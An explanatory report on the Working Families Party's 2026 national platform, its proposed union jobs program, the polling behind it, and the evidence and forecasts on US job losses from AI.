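# The Working Families Party's 2026 jobs plan and job losses from AI

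## The party, the launch and what the platform says

The Working Families Party is a left-wing American party that works mostly inside the Democratic Party, backing progressive Democrats instead of running its own candidates against them. On 21 April 2026 it launched a national platform, the Working Families Guarantee (the Guarantee), which lists economic promises on housing, healthcare, jobs, childcare and family leave. The jobs promise is a national program to place workers in union jobs, which the party's leaders presented as an answer to the job losses that many people expect from artificial intelligence. The platform describes the program in a single ten-word line and doesn't give its size, cost or eligibility rules.

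### A party that shares its candidates

Labor unions and community groups founded the party in New York in 1998, when President Bill Clinton was moving the national Democrats toward the center. According to The New Republic's *The Third Party That's Pushing the Democrats Left*, the founders wanted to give frustrated progressives a party to vote for without helping Republicans by taking votes from Democrats. An ordinary third party has trouble avoiding this, because if a tenth of the electorate leaves the Democrat for someone further left, the Republican may win with well under half the vote.

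New York election law allows a way around this called fusion voting, in which two or more parties nominate the same person. The candidate's name appears on each party's ballot line, and the voter picks one. Officials count the votes on each line separately, then add them together. A vote for a Democrat on the Working Families line helps that Democrat as much as a vote on the Democratic line, and the separate counts publicly show how many voters chose the smaller party's line.

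In its first test, in 1998, the party nominated Peter Vallone, the Democratic candidate for governor. He received about 1.57 million votes, 51,325 of them on the Working Families line. Vallone lost, but the new party won an automatic place on future ballots, which state law then gave to any party whose line drew 50,000 votes for governor. The threshold has since risen to 130,000 votes or 2% of the total, whichever is greater, and a party must meet it in every election for governor or president.

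Fusion gives a small party some bargaining power. In 2010 Dannel Malloy became governor of Connecticut by fewer votes than he received on the party's line. Fusion also ties the party to candidates it may not like much, because it needs a popular name at the top of its line to keep that line. The New Republic counts the endorsement of Governor Andrew Cuomo in 2014 among the compromises the party made to survive. Four years later the party nominated the actor Cynthia Nixon against Cuomo, but gave him its line after she lost the Democratic primary.

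The 2026 race for governor of New York followed the usual pattern, with the party endorsing the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul. The September endorsement gave her a second ballot line against the Republican Bruce Blakeman, according to *Working Families Party endorses Hochul for reelection* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. The state party then campaigned for its own line as much as for the governor. Its campaign site, *Build Power for Working People* (2026), let visitors pledge to vote for Hochul on that line. Winger (2026), in *Working Families Party Hits New Vote Record in New York State*, put the line's share of the vote for governor at 6.10% in unofficial results, against 3.84% for the rival Conservative Party. That result moves the party up to the third row on New York ballots for the next four years. David Mirtz, a co-chair of the party in New York City,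 put the count at over 370,000 votes in The Chief's *The Working Families Party and the midterms*.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that states may ban fusion, and few states allow it. The practice is common today only in New York and Connecticut. Oregon has a weaker version in which a candidate can list several party labels beside a single ballot entry. The party had still established itself in 18 states by 2020, The New Republic reports, and its website still lists 18. In most of them it can offer a Democrat an endorsement but no ballot line, and the endorsement matters most in a Democratic primary.

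The party first endorsed a candidate in a national race in December 2015, when it backed Bernie Sanders for president. In 2020 it started a program to endorse House and Senate candidates across the country. The people it helps to elect sit in Congress as Democrats. When *What happened on Tuesday*, the party's statement after the midterms, refers to "new WFP members of Congress" (Ackerman, 2026), it means Democrats who ran with the party's endorsement. Only about 69,000 Americans were registered as Working Families voters in July 2026.

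In those midterms, on 3 November 2026, the Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. All 435 House seats and 35 of the 100 Senate seats were up for election. According to the Associated Press' *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026), the Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats and well over the 218 House seats needed for a majority. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Donald Trump remains president, and within hours of the result he threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda. The Democrats are far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a national jobs program would need the signature of Trump or a later president.

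### The launch

The Guarantee began as a research project at Working Families Power, the party's sister organization, which polled working-class voters in 2025. The two are legally distinct, and the party says Working Families Power handles organizing, leadership training and public education on policy. On 20 April 2026, party members voted to adopt the Guarantee as their guiding agenda.

The party launched the platform publicly the next day. It had given the text in advance to NOTUS, a Washington news site, which published the first report, *The Working Families Party Wants Democrats to Embrace a Jobs Program*. The report led with the jobs program and included an interview with Maurice Mitchell, the party's national director. Mitchell also spoke at a press conference in Washington that day, which Mother Jones covered in *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Julie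 Gonzales, a Colorado state senator then challenging Senator John Hickenlooper in the Democratic primary, also spoke for the platform.

Both outlets presented the launch as part of a dispute between the Democratic left and center. Representative Delia Ramirez of Illinois told NOTUS that the planks were "a litmus test for anyone who cares about working people". Centrist think tanks such as Third Way and the Searchlight Institute were on the other side, and Searchlight opposes limits on building data centers. Mitchell complained to The New Republic that Democrats were relying on a backlash against Trump and had no unifying program of their own.

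Mitchell also insisted that the program was practical. Independent Political Report's *Working Families Party Unveils "Working Families Guarantee" National Policy Agenda* (2026) quotes an email to supporters in which he cited the party's victories on paid leave in Connecticut and New Jersey and on wider access to childcare in New Mexico. These are fair examples for two of the planks, but none of them is a jobs program, and a state record on paid leave is weak evidence that the federal government could place large numbers of people in union work. NOTUS recalled that some progressives promoted federal jobs programs during Trump's first term and that Democratic leaders lost interest partly because of the cost.

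The New Republic called the Guarantee the party's first national platform. The Working Families Party's *The Peoples Charter* (2020), published that October and updated in early 2021, was also national in scope and responded to the pandemic, the economic collapse, police killings and climate disasters. The New Republic's description is right if the charter counts as a manifesto for a crisis year rather than a platform. Mitchell made a narrower claim, that the party had for the first time set out how it would govern if it had the power to.

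### What the text contains

The Working Families Party's whole platform, *The Working Families Guarantee*, fits on one web page. In May 2026, the page listed five planks, each with a heading and a single line of text, followed by two ways to achieve them, "Tax the rich" and "Get big money out of politics". The jobs plank is headed "A good job to support your family", and the only text under it is "A national jobs program to place workers in union jobs".

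News reports filled in a good deal that the lines leave out.

| Plank | The platform's line | What the reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Lower rents, mortgages and utility costs | Nothing of substance |
| Healthcare | Guaranteed healthcare for all | A single-payer system, in which the government is the insurer (NOTUS) |
| Jobs | A national jobs program to place workers in union jobs | A purpose, helping with job losses from AI (NOTUS); two fields of work, green infrastructure and healthcare (Mother Jones, from Gonzales) |
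| Childcare | Guaranteed low-cost childcare | Subsidies (Independent Political Report) |
| Leave | 12 weeks of family and medical leave | Pay during the leave, for all employees (NOTUS) |

The last row omits the word "paid." Federal law has given many American workers 12 weeks of unpaid family and medical leave since 1993, so read literally, the plank offers them little they don't already have. The party surely means paid leave, since Mitchell's own examples were paid leave programs. But readers need other sources to understand much of the Guarantee, the jobs line most of all.

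The reports disagree on the number of points. Independent Political Report counts five proposals and treats taxation and money in politics as ways to achieve them. NOTUS calls the Guarantee a "six-point platform" without numbering the points. The sixth is probably higher taxes on the wealthy, because the article mentions them along with the five planks and leaves out money in politics. Both reports cover the same five planks, and five is the better count because it matches the layout of the page.

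The platform's only statement on funding is "Tax the rich." The New Republic wrote that a wealth tax on billionaires, like the one Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, would pay for everything.

### A jobs program is not a job guarantee

Three terms need defining before the jobs line can be judged. The first is "union job", which means a job where a contract between an employer and a union sets the pay and conditions. The employer may be private or public, and the work may be anything from nursing to laying cable.

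A jobs program is public spending that creates jobs or places people in them. Its budget limits the number of places, so someone must decide who gets one. A job guarantee is a legal right to a publicly funded job for any adult who wants one. If a town has 1,000 people out of work and a jobs program pays for 300 positions, the other 700 have no right to a job. Under a job guarantee, all 1,000 could demand work, and the government would have to fund a job for everyone who did. Congress sets the cost of a program in advance, but the cost of a guarantee rises with unemployment. Supporters of a guarantee see that as an advantage, while critics worry about it.

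The platform's name makes it easy to confuse a jobs program with a jobs guarantee. Mother Jones first describes the plank as a program to place Americans in union jobs, then remarks that "a jobs guarantee" has had little success since the Works Progress Administration, the federal agency that hired unemployed people during the Great Depression. That agency ran a very large jobs program but never gave every jobless adult a right to a job.

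As worded, the Guarantee promises a jobs program. The word "guaranteed" appears in the lines on healthcare and childcare but not in the line on jobs. Further down the page, the party does promise "guaranteed universal programs" for every American, which is some evidence for a broader reading, since a universal program of union jobs would come close to a job guarantee. But one broad sentence is weak support for an open-ended legal right that the jobs plank doesn't mention, so it is safer to read the plank as promising only a program.

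The word "place" in the line is also ambiguous. It could mean matching people with existing vacancies or paying for new positions. Matching would be far cheaper but would do little when vacancies were becoming scarce.

### How far the platform is about AI

The platform page does not mention artificial intelligence, automation, software or data centers. It blames billionaires, chief executives and the politicians they have bought for holding down paychecks.

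The connection with AI came from the launch. In the NOTUS interview, Mitchell described a choice between a "pro-robot" and a "pro-people" direction, and spoke of public anger over data centers and what AI might mean for blue-collar and white-collar jobs. NOTUS added, in its own words, that fear of massive job losses from AI had helped lead the party to include the jobs program. Mother Jones presented the program as the party's plan to counter such losses. The New Republic and Independent Political Report described the same platform without mentioning AI.

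At the launch, it was Gonzales who gave the program some content, with jobs in green infrastructure and healthcare. But the harms she named were corporations shipping jobs overseas, cutting wages and breaking unions. Democrats on the left have made these complaints for decades, and a program to address them would look much the same without AI.

Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic Michigan state senator who ran for the U.S. Senate in 2026, proposed a jobs program designed around AI. NOTUS reported that she wanted federal money for apprenticeships that would train early-career workers for jobs resilient to automation. She also wanted larger unemployment benefits for workers whose employers had replaced them with AI. Such a plan requires deciding which occupations are safe from automation and which workers lost their jobs to AI. The Guarantee's one line requires neither decision, and it would apply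 equally to a worker whose factory had moved abroad and one whose employer had bought an AI system.

"Anti-AI" is a poor description of the platform. Congress could enact all five planks and leave companies as free to build and use AI as they are now. At most, the jobs program would soften one consequence of AI. The label suits the party's wider politics better. In a statement after the midterms, Ackerman listed "pausing data centers" as part of the party's agenda and asked Democratic leaders to stand up to Big Tech. The Mother Jones headline described the party as riding an anti-AI wave, which is an accurate claim about the public mood and the party's use of it. Mitchell offered voters a jobs plank that could have appeared in any left-wing platform of the past half-century, at a time when AI had given them a new reason to want it.

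### Who signed

The party published the Guarantee with a list of the members of Congress and candidates who endorsed it and pledged to fight for it. In May 2026 the list had 33 names, all Democrats. Eighteen were sitting members of Congress: Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Jeff Merkley of Oregon, and 15 representatives from 14 states, including Ro Khanna of California, Pramila Jayapal of Washington and Greg Casar of Texas. That was roughly 7% of the Democrats in each chamber. The New Republic judged that support from 18 sitting members would have been impossible even five years earlier, and reported that the party hoped to add more in the midterms.

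The other 15 were candidates. Three were running for the Senate: Gonzales in Colorado, Charles Booker in Kentucky and Graham Platner in Maine. Twelve were running for the House, including four in California and Robert White in the District of Columbia, whose delegate cannot vote on the passage of bills.

A candidate can have the party's endorsement without signing the platform. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, perhaps the best-known member of the House left, ran in 2026 as a candidate of the New York Working Families Party but is not on the party's May list of signers. Bob Brooks, a firefighter and union leader running in Pennsylvania's 7th district, appears in the first NOTUS report among the prominent candidates who supported the platform, but he is not on the May list either. He may have dropped off the list or never formally joined it, or NOTUS may have confused the party's support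 for him with his support for the platform. Counts of the signers should leave him out unless better evidence turns up.

A signature also doesn't show how large a program the signer wants. The signers endorsed a program with no budget, eligibility rule or bill number, so a senator who wanted a small placement service and a candidate who wanted a job for every unemployed adult could both have signed in good faith.

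## The polling behind the jobs plank

Maurice Mitchell told The New Republic in April 2026 that the platform's ideas were "really popular and not very controversial" anywhere except Capitol Hill. The best published evidence of support for the jobs plank is a 2023 Working Families Power poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported a job guarantee. The party later included a smaller promise, a jobs program, in its platform. Working Families Power also polled working-class voters about AI and released the results in June 2026, two months after the platform's launch. Press reports on those results mention no question about public jobs.

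### Who counts as working class

Working Families Power began its research in the spring of 2023 with the polling firm HIT Strategies and the Justice Research Group. They ran focus groups and surveyed more than 5,000 registered voters.

Many American polls treat everyone without a four-year college degree as working class. The party's side complained in CT Examiner's *Understanding the Working Class* (2024) that this can put the millionaire owner of a car dealership in the same class as the salesmen. The researchers therefore looked at income and type of occupation as well as education. By their estimate 63% of the electorate was working class, 20% was middle class and 11% was upper-middle or upper class. They split the working class into lower (13% of the electorate), middle (25%) and upper (25%) groups.

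How pollsters define the working class affects the politics of their sample. Some let people describe their own class, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call themselves working class, even after allowing for education, income and occupation. Pew Research Center's *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?* puts the shares at 67% and 55%. A sample of self-described working-class voters will therefore tend to lean further right than one Working Families Power would draw.

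### The 69% for a job guarantee

The pollsters asked voters whether they supported a national job guarantee, described as "stable, good-paying work" for anyone who needs it. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 69% of working-class voters somewhat or totally supported it, compared with 39% of upper-class voters. Working-class support was slightly higher than for a public healthcare program like Medicare for All (64%) and slightly lower than for a crackdown on rent-gouging landlords (74%).

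The researchers also sorted working-class voters into seven groups of similar size, based on their values and politics. *What Does The Working Class Really Believe?*, by the political strategist Waleed Shahid, describes each group and gives the views of four of them on a job guarantee.

| Group | Who they are | View of a job guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Next Gen Left | Mostly renters, irregular voters | Not given; the most left-wing group overall |
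| Mainstream Liberals | Mostly women, middle-aged or older | Not given; the second most left-wing group |
| Tuned Out Persuadables | Mostly women; 46% have household incomes under $45,000 | Strong support |
| Anti-Woke Traditionalists | More men than women; 44% non-white; socially conservative | Support |
| Diverse Disaffected Conservatives | 61% men; 56% under 40; low incomes | Not given; jobs are among their main concerns |
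| Secure Suburban Moderates | Mostly white, older and female; two-thirds own homes | Among the least supportive |
| Core MAGA | Mostly white, older and male; 75% own homes | Little support |

The two groups least supportive of a guarantee are also the two most financially secure, and some socially conservative voters like the idea. That helps the party's case that economic promises can win people who disagree with it on other issues. But the survey covered registered voters, many of whom don't vote. According to CT Examiner, Core MAGA voters turn out at much higher rates than the other groups, so support among people who vote is probably below 69%.

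Shahid dates the survey to August 2023. Johnson (2024), writing for Common Dreams on 16 September 2024, said that the pollsters had done it "last August", which a reader could easily take to mean the previous month. The figure was more than two and a half years old when the party launched the platform, and it comes from a time when far fewer people were worried about AI taking jobs.

The poll also measures support for a job guarantee rather than the limited program in the platform. Many supporters of a guarantee would presumably accept the smaller program, but some might lose interest if they learned they wouldn't qualify. The reported wording doesn't mention unions.

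### The polls of 2025

The party's next published survey, conducted online in early 2025 with 1,545 registered voters, mainly tested its name and slogans (Dinkin, Gold and Chavez, 2025, *Recent Polling*). Half the sample read messages attributed to the Democratic Party, and the other half read the same messages attributed to the Working Families Party. Voters found the Working Families Party more believable on the cost of living and on housing. Only 42% knew it well enough to rate it, and those who did were twice as likely to like it as to dislike it. The memo reports no result for a jobs program.

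The Working Families Party says its sister organization polled working-class voters every quarter in 2025 to find policies "that would have majority support". These polls shaped the platform. Neither organization appears to have released the questions or the results, so outsiders can't check whether the pollsters tested the jobs line or how much support it got.

The stated purpose of these polls is another reason for caution. If a pollster tests many policies and keeps those with the highest scores, some will have scored well because of flattering wording or a lucky sample, and those will tend to do worse in the next poll.

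### The June 2026 poll on AI

Working Families Power first shared the results of its AI poll with The New Republic. The pollsters contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. They used a stricter definition of the working class than in 2023, one that also considered homeownership and whether a person had savings or other security to fall back on after losing a job. The two surveys are hard to compare because the newer one leaves out some of the more comfortable people the older one included.

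In the new poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% worried that it could affect their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them. Most respondents (58%) thought AI would hurt working-class families overall, and majorities also expected harm to truck drivers, retail and service workers, office staff, and writers and designers.

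Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that more people expected harm than benefit for teachers and healthcare support workers. Healthcare is one of the two fields where Julie Gonzales said the party's program would create jobs, so some voters may doubt that the healthcare jobs would last.

Common Dreams also gives the figures for three policies:

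- 84% supported free training or education for all workers displaced by AI.
- 79% supported rules making companies share the productivity gains from AI through higher pay, better benefits and shorter hours.
- 69% supported a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going into an unemployment fund.

The pollsters seem not to have asked about a public jobs program. Common Dreams calls the tax, at 69%, the least popular policy in the poll. If a jobs program had been on the list, it would therefore have scored at least 69%, and a party campaigning for one would have had every reason to publicize that. Ravi Mangla, a spokesperson for both organizations, instead talked about mass retraining and benefits for laid-off workers. The full questionnaire would show whether the pollsters asked, but it doesn't appear to be public.

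### What the wording does

The New Republic printed one of the poll's statements, which includes the words "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Seventy-three percent agreed with the statement, but few people would probably object to it, and it offers no competing view. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats, asked 6,594 people to choose between two options. The government could help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, or encourage companies to innovate and outcompete the rest of the world, even if jobs disappeared. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 58% chose helping workers, a smaller majority than in the first poll, while 20% chose encouraging innovation and 22% were unsure.

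Blue Rose also asked people whether they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. The share was 56% when the question mentioned AI and 52% when it didn't. The first figure should be no higher than the second, because anyone worried about losing a job to AI is worried about losing a job. The likely explanation is that mentioning AI brings a threat to mind and adds a few points, while most of the worry is general insecurity about work. Some of the 62% in the party's poll probably has the same origin.

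Small differences in wording also matter when comparing polls. In a Quinnipiac poll in the spring of 2026, 70% of Americans thought widespread use of AI would reduce the number of jobs, Mother Jones reported. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of workers believed AI *can* create more opportunity than it eliminates. A person could easily give both answers, since the second question is only about what is possible.

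A sponsor can influence a poll without altering the data, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to release. Working Families Power had an interest in finding demand for government action, but its 73% is close to Quinnipiac's 70%, and other pollsters have found the same fear, so the result on job losses is credible. The policy results have less outside support.

### How worried the public is

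Concern about AI and jobs was widespread in early 2026, but other issues mattered more to most people. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising faster than any other. In the same research, people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the number of American jobs outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 49 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the US economy as a whole.

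*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. By October, people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 points, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. The March and October numbers come from different questions, so they don't show that people became less gloomy. They do suggest that a large part of the public expects a richer country with fewer jobs, the situation the party's leaders described when they presented the plank.

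Fewer people see a threat to their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's September 2026 finding that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This is less than half the 62% in the party's poll. Gallup asked workers about their own jobs, while the party's question also covered household income and the jobs of friends and relatives. Both figures may be accurate, but Gallup's gives a better idea of how many workers think they might need a new job.

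About four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expect AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative that Semafor reported.

### Whether voters want the government to create jobs

The most useful evidence for the plank comes from outside the party. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked what the government should put first in protecting Americans from AI job losses. Among respondents, 54% chose creating good-paying jobs, 17% chose direct payments and 15% chose no intervention. Even among Trump voters, 51% chose jobs. However, the jobs option was worded only as the government should "ensure there are new jobs available", which could mean hiring people directly, subsidizing private employers or something else. There was no mention of unions or cost in the option.

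The same survey's results on funding are less helpful to the party. When Blue Rose asked how to pay for a program to protect workers from AI job loss, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27% preferred a tax on people worth more than $50 million, which is closer to the Guarantee's "Tax the rich".

Blue Rose also tested campaign videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. One sample script promises a guaranteed new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI. It opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which could make almost any remedy look attractive.

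### What happens when the program has a price

The party's own polling provides some of the clearest evidence of resistance. In July 2026 the Working Families Party (2026) surveyed 1,203 registered voters in 18 closely contested House districts, with extra interviews in Michigan. Of these voters, 54% said they would be more likely to consider a candidate who supported avoiding "broad new programs that could require higher taxes or deficits", while 38% said they would be less likely. But 51% said they would be more likely to consider a candidate who supported raising taxes on wealthy people and large corporations to pay for public services, while 37% said less likely. A national jobs program is a broad new program that the party would fund by taxing the rich, so opponents and supporters could each describe it in terms that most of these voters like.

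Surveys of the working class show a similar split. In *Working-Class Social and Economic Attitudes*, Abbott, Guastella and colleagues (2025) analyzed 128 questions from three long-running academic surveys. They defined the working class as people without a four-year degree in the bottom two-thirds of incomes. This group was more supportive than richer Americans of raising the minimum wage and protecting jobs from foreign competition, but less supportive of large new government programs and higher taxes on the wealthy. The jobs plank combines elements of both kinds of policy. Between 2008 and 2022, working-class people were on average only 3 to 5 points more egalitarian than everyone else on economic questions. The 2023 survey found a much larger gap of 30 points between the working and upper classes on a job guarantee. The gaps differ partly because Working Families Power's upper class is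 a small group at the top, while Abbott and colleagues compared the working class with everyone above it.

A few months after the 2023 survey, the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, and the pollster YouGov questioned 860 working-class voters, whom they defined by education alone. Only 19% wanted a large federal government focused on inequality, according to Brookings' *What today's working class wants from political leaders* (2023). When asked which policies would most help working people get ahead, 74% chose public investment in apprenticeships and career training, and 15% chose a federal push for stronger unions. These results are compatible with the 69% support for a job guarantee, because people often dislike "big government" in general but want particular things it could provide. But they suggest that it would be easier to win support for training than for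 the union part of the plank.

Polling that includes opposing arguments is more favorable to the party. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops economic policies for AI, worked with Blue Rose to test 79 proposals on 56,000 people. Respondents read short arguments for and against a proposal, then had to choose between supporting and opposing it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 proposals had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did better than those on taxation, income support or ownership. That is a good sign for a jobs program, though a sentence of criticism in a survey is much milder than months of campaign advertising about its cost.

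## What is known about jobs lost to AI

By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The best evidence of harm is that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. This problem is narrower than the one the party's leaders described when they presented the jobs plank, though it may be an early stage of it.

Nobody can count the jobs lost to AI directly, because payroll records show that a job ended but not why. Researchers can instead add up the layoffs that employers blame on AI, compare occupations where AI can do much of the work with occupations where it can't, or track the total unemployment rate. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks buys an AI system and, over two years, doesn't replace 20 clerks who leave. A count of layoffs would miss those 20 jobs because the insurer laid nobody off. A comparison of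 occupations would pick up the loss but couldn't prove that AI caused it. The unemployment rate would rise only if the people who might have filled those jobs looked for work and found none.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Its annual summary, *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), lists 54,836 cuts attributed to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the 1,206,374 total. Some sources give the figure as 54,694, but that count stops at November.

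Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The percentage jumped partly because total announced cuts fell by 41%, largely because the federal government didn't repeat its mass layoffs of early 2025. If the total had been the same as in those months of 2025, the AI cuts would have been about 12% of it.

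The monthly totals of announced job cuts attributed to AI vary widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, because a few big announcements can dominate them. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts and employers in Ohio announced 15,790 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Procter & Gamble, which has its headquarters in Cincinnati, announced a plan that month to cut 20–30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, giving AI as one reason. This four-year plan therefore probably accounts for much of November's AI total, and many of the affected workers may keep their jobs for years.

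Employers' explanations are also unreliable. A company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors it is automating, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Challenger counted another 20,219 cuts in 2025 under a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Adding those would raise that year's AI count by more than a third.

Challenger's count leaves out many job losses. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns users of the data that it omits jobs companies eliminate in small batches over a long period and doesn't separate layoffs from positions left empty when people leave. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to a government survey, more than Challenger recorded in all of 2025. Bills in Congress would make companies report AI layoffs, but for now the figure of 142,393 could be well above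 or well below the true number.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymized data from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning the extent to which a language model could do their tasks. It then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

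Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, but there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The study's headline figure of 19% is that shortfall of 21 divided by 110, so it measures the gap between the two sets of jobs, not the fall in employment. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened.

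Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6% across their sample over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs is compatible with this growth because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs, so a 19% shortfall in that group amounts to roughly 1% of all employment at most.

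The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Strictly speaking, reduced hiring isn't displacement, since graduates who never get a first job haven't lost one. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

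They also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to see how people use AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model, but didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. A general slump in hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so this is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

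But the study doesn't establish cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. In the simplest comparison, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Anything other than AI that made employers less keen on young graduates could therefore explain part of the gap. But a degree consists largely of the kind of written knowledge that language models have learned, so allowing for education may also remove some of AI's real effect.

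Exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a weaker version of the same pattern. But the gap remains when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the shortfall, but nobody has shown how much.

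### Studies that find little or no effect

Several American studies have looked for a broader disruption and found none. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, using the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. That share was rising only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

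Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment had risen more since 2022 among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed, the opposite of what mass displacement by AI would produce.

Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result in March 2026. According to the business blog Digital Applied (2026), they found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and others. They did find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell 14%, but called the drop only marginally significant.

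These results conflict with the Stanford study less than they seem to. Government household surveys reach too few 23-year-old programmers or customer service agents to measure their employment precisely, so a study based on them can rule out a large upheaval across the job market but may miss a drop in employment within a small group. The Stanford researchers and the skeptics agree about the economy as a whole.

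### Unemployment at 4%

The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October. About 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

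But the same release showed that employers shed 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because the labor force, the people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

Economists interpreted the jobs report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" and argued that hiring was slow because most people who wanted work already had it. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas saw an economy settling into slow job growth, with productivity gains making up more of the difference. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described a labor market with little hiring or firing, in which prices were rising faster than wages. CBS News' *U.S.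 labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution.

None of the economists Rainey quotes blamed AI. Husby's account is the most compatible with a role for AI, which could be one source of the higher productivity. The low-hiring market Long describes would be hard on new graduates with or without AI. If Weinberg is right, a large jobs program would have trouble finding people without jobs and would have to hire workers away from other employers.

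The unemployment rate can be low despite a good deal of harm to workers, partly because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The broader U-4 rate includes those who gave up because they thought no work was available, but not those who stayed in school or retired early. Both rates count a computer science graduate working in a café as employed.

### The forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed in a labor force of about 170 million. Unemployment has since fallen slightly, but the period he gave runs until 2030. Amodei sees new models before the public does, which is a reason to take him seriously. But his company sells those models, and he published no calculation behind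 the figures.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. That is less than 5% of all tasks. Many economists expect slow adoption because a company has to reorganize its work, check the results and often pay for new systems before AI saves it any labor.

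Acemoglu's estimate depends on what AI could do and what it cost when he made it. His 23% figure came from research on computer vision, and AI has improved quickly since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a software engineering test rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. An estimate made with today's systems would presumably be higher, though companies would still have to reorganize around them.

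### Why the calm so far may not last

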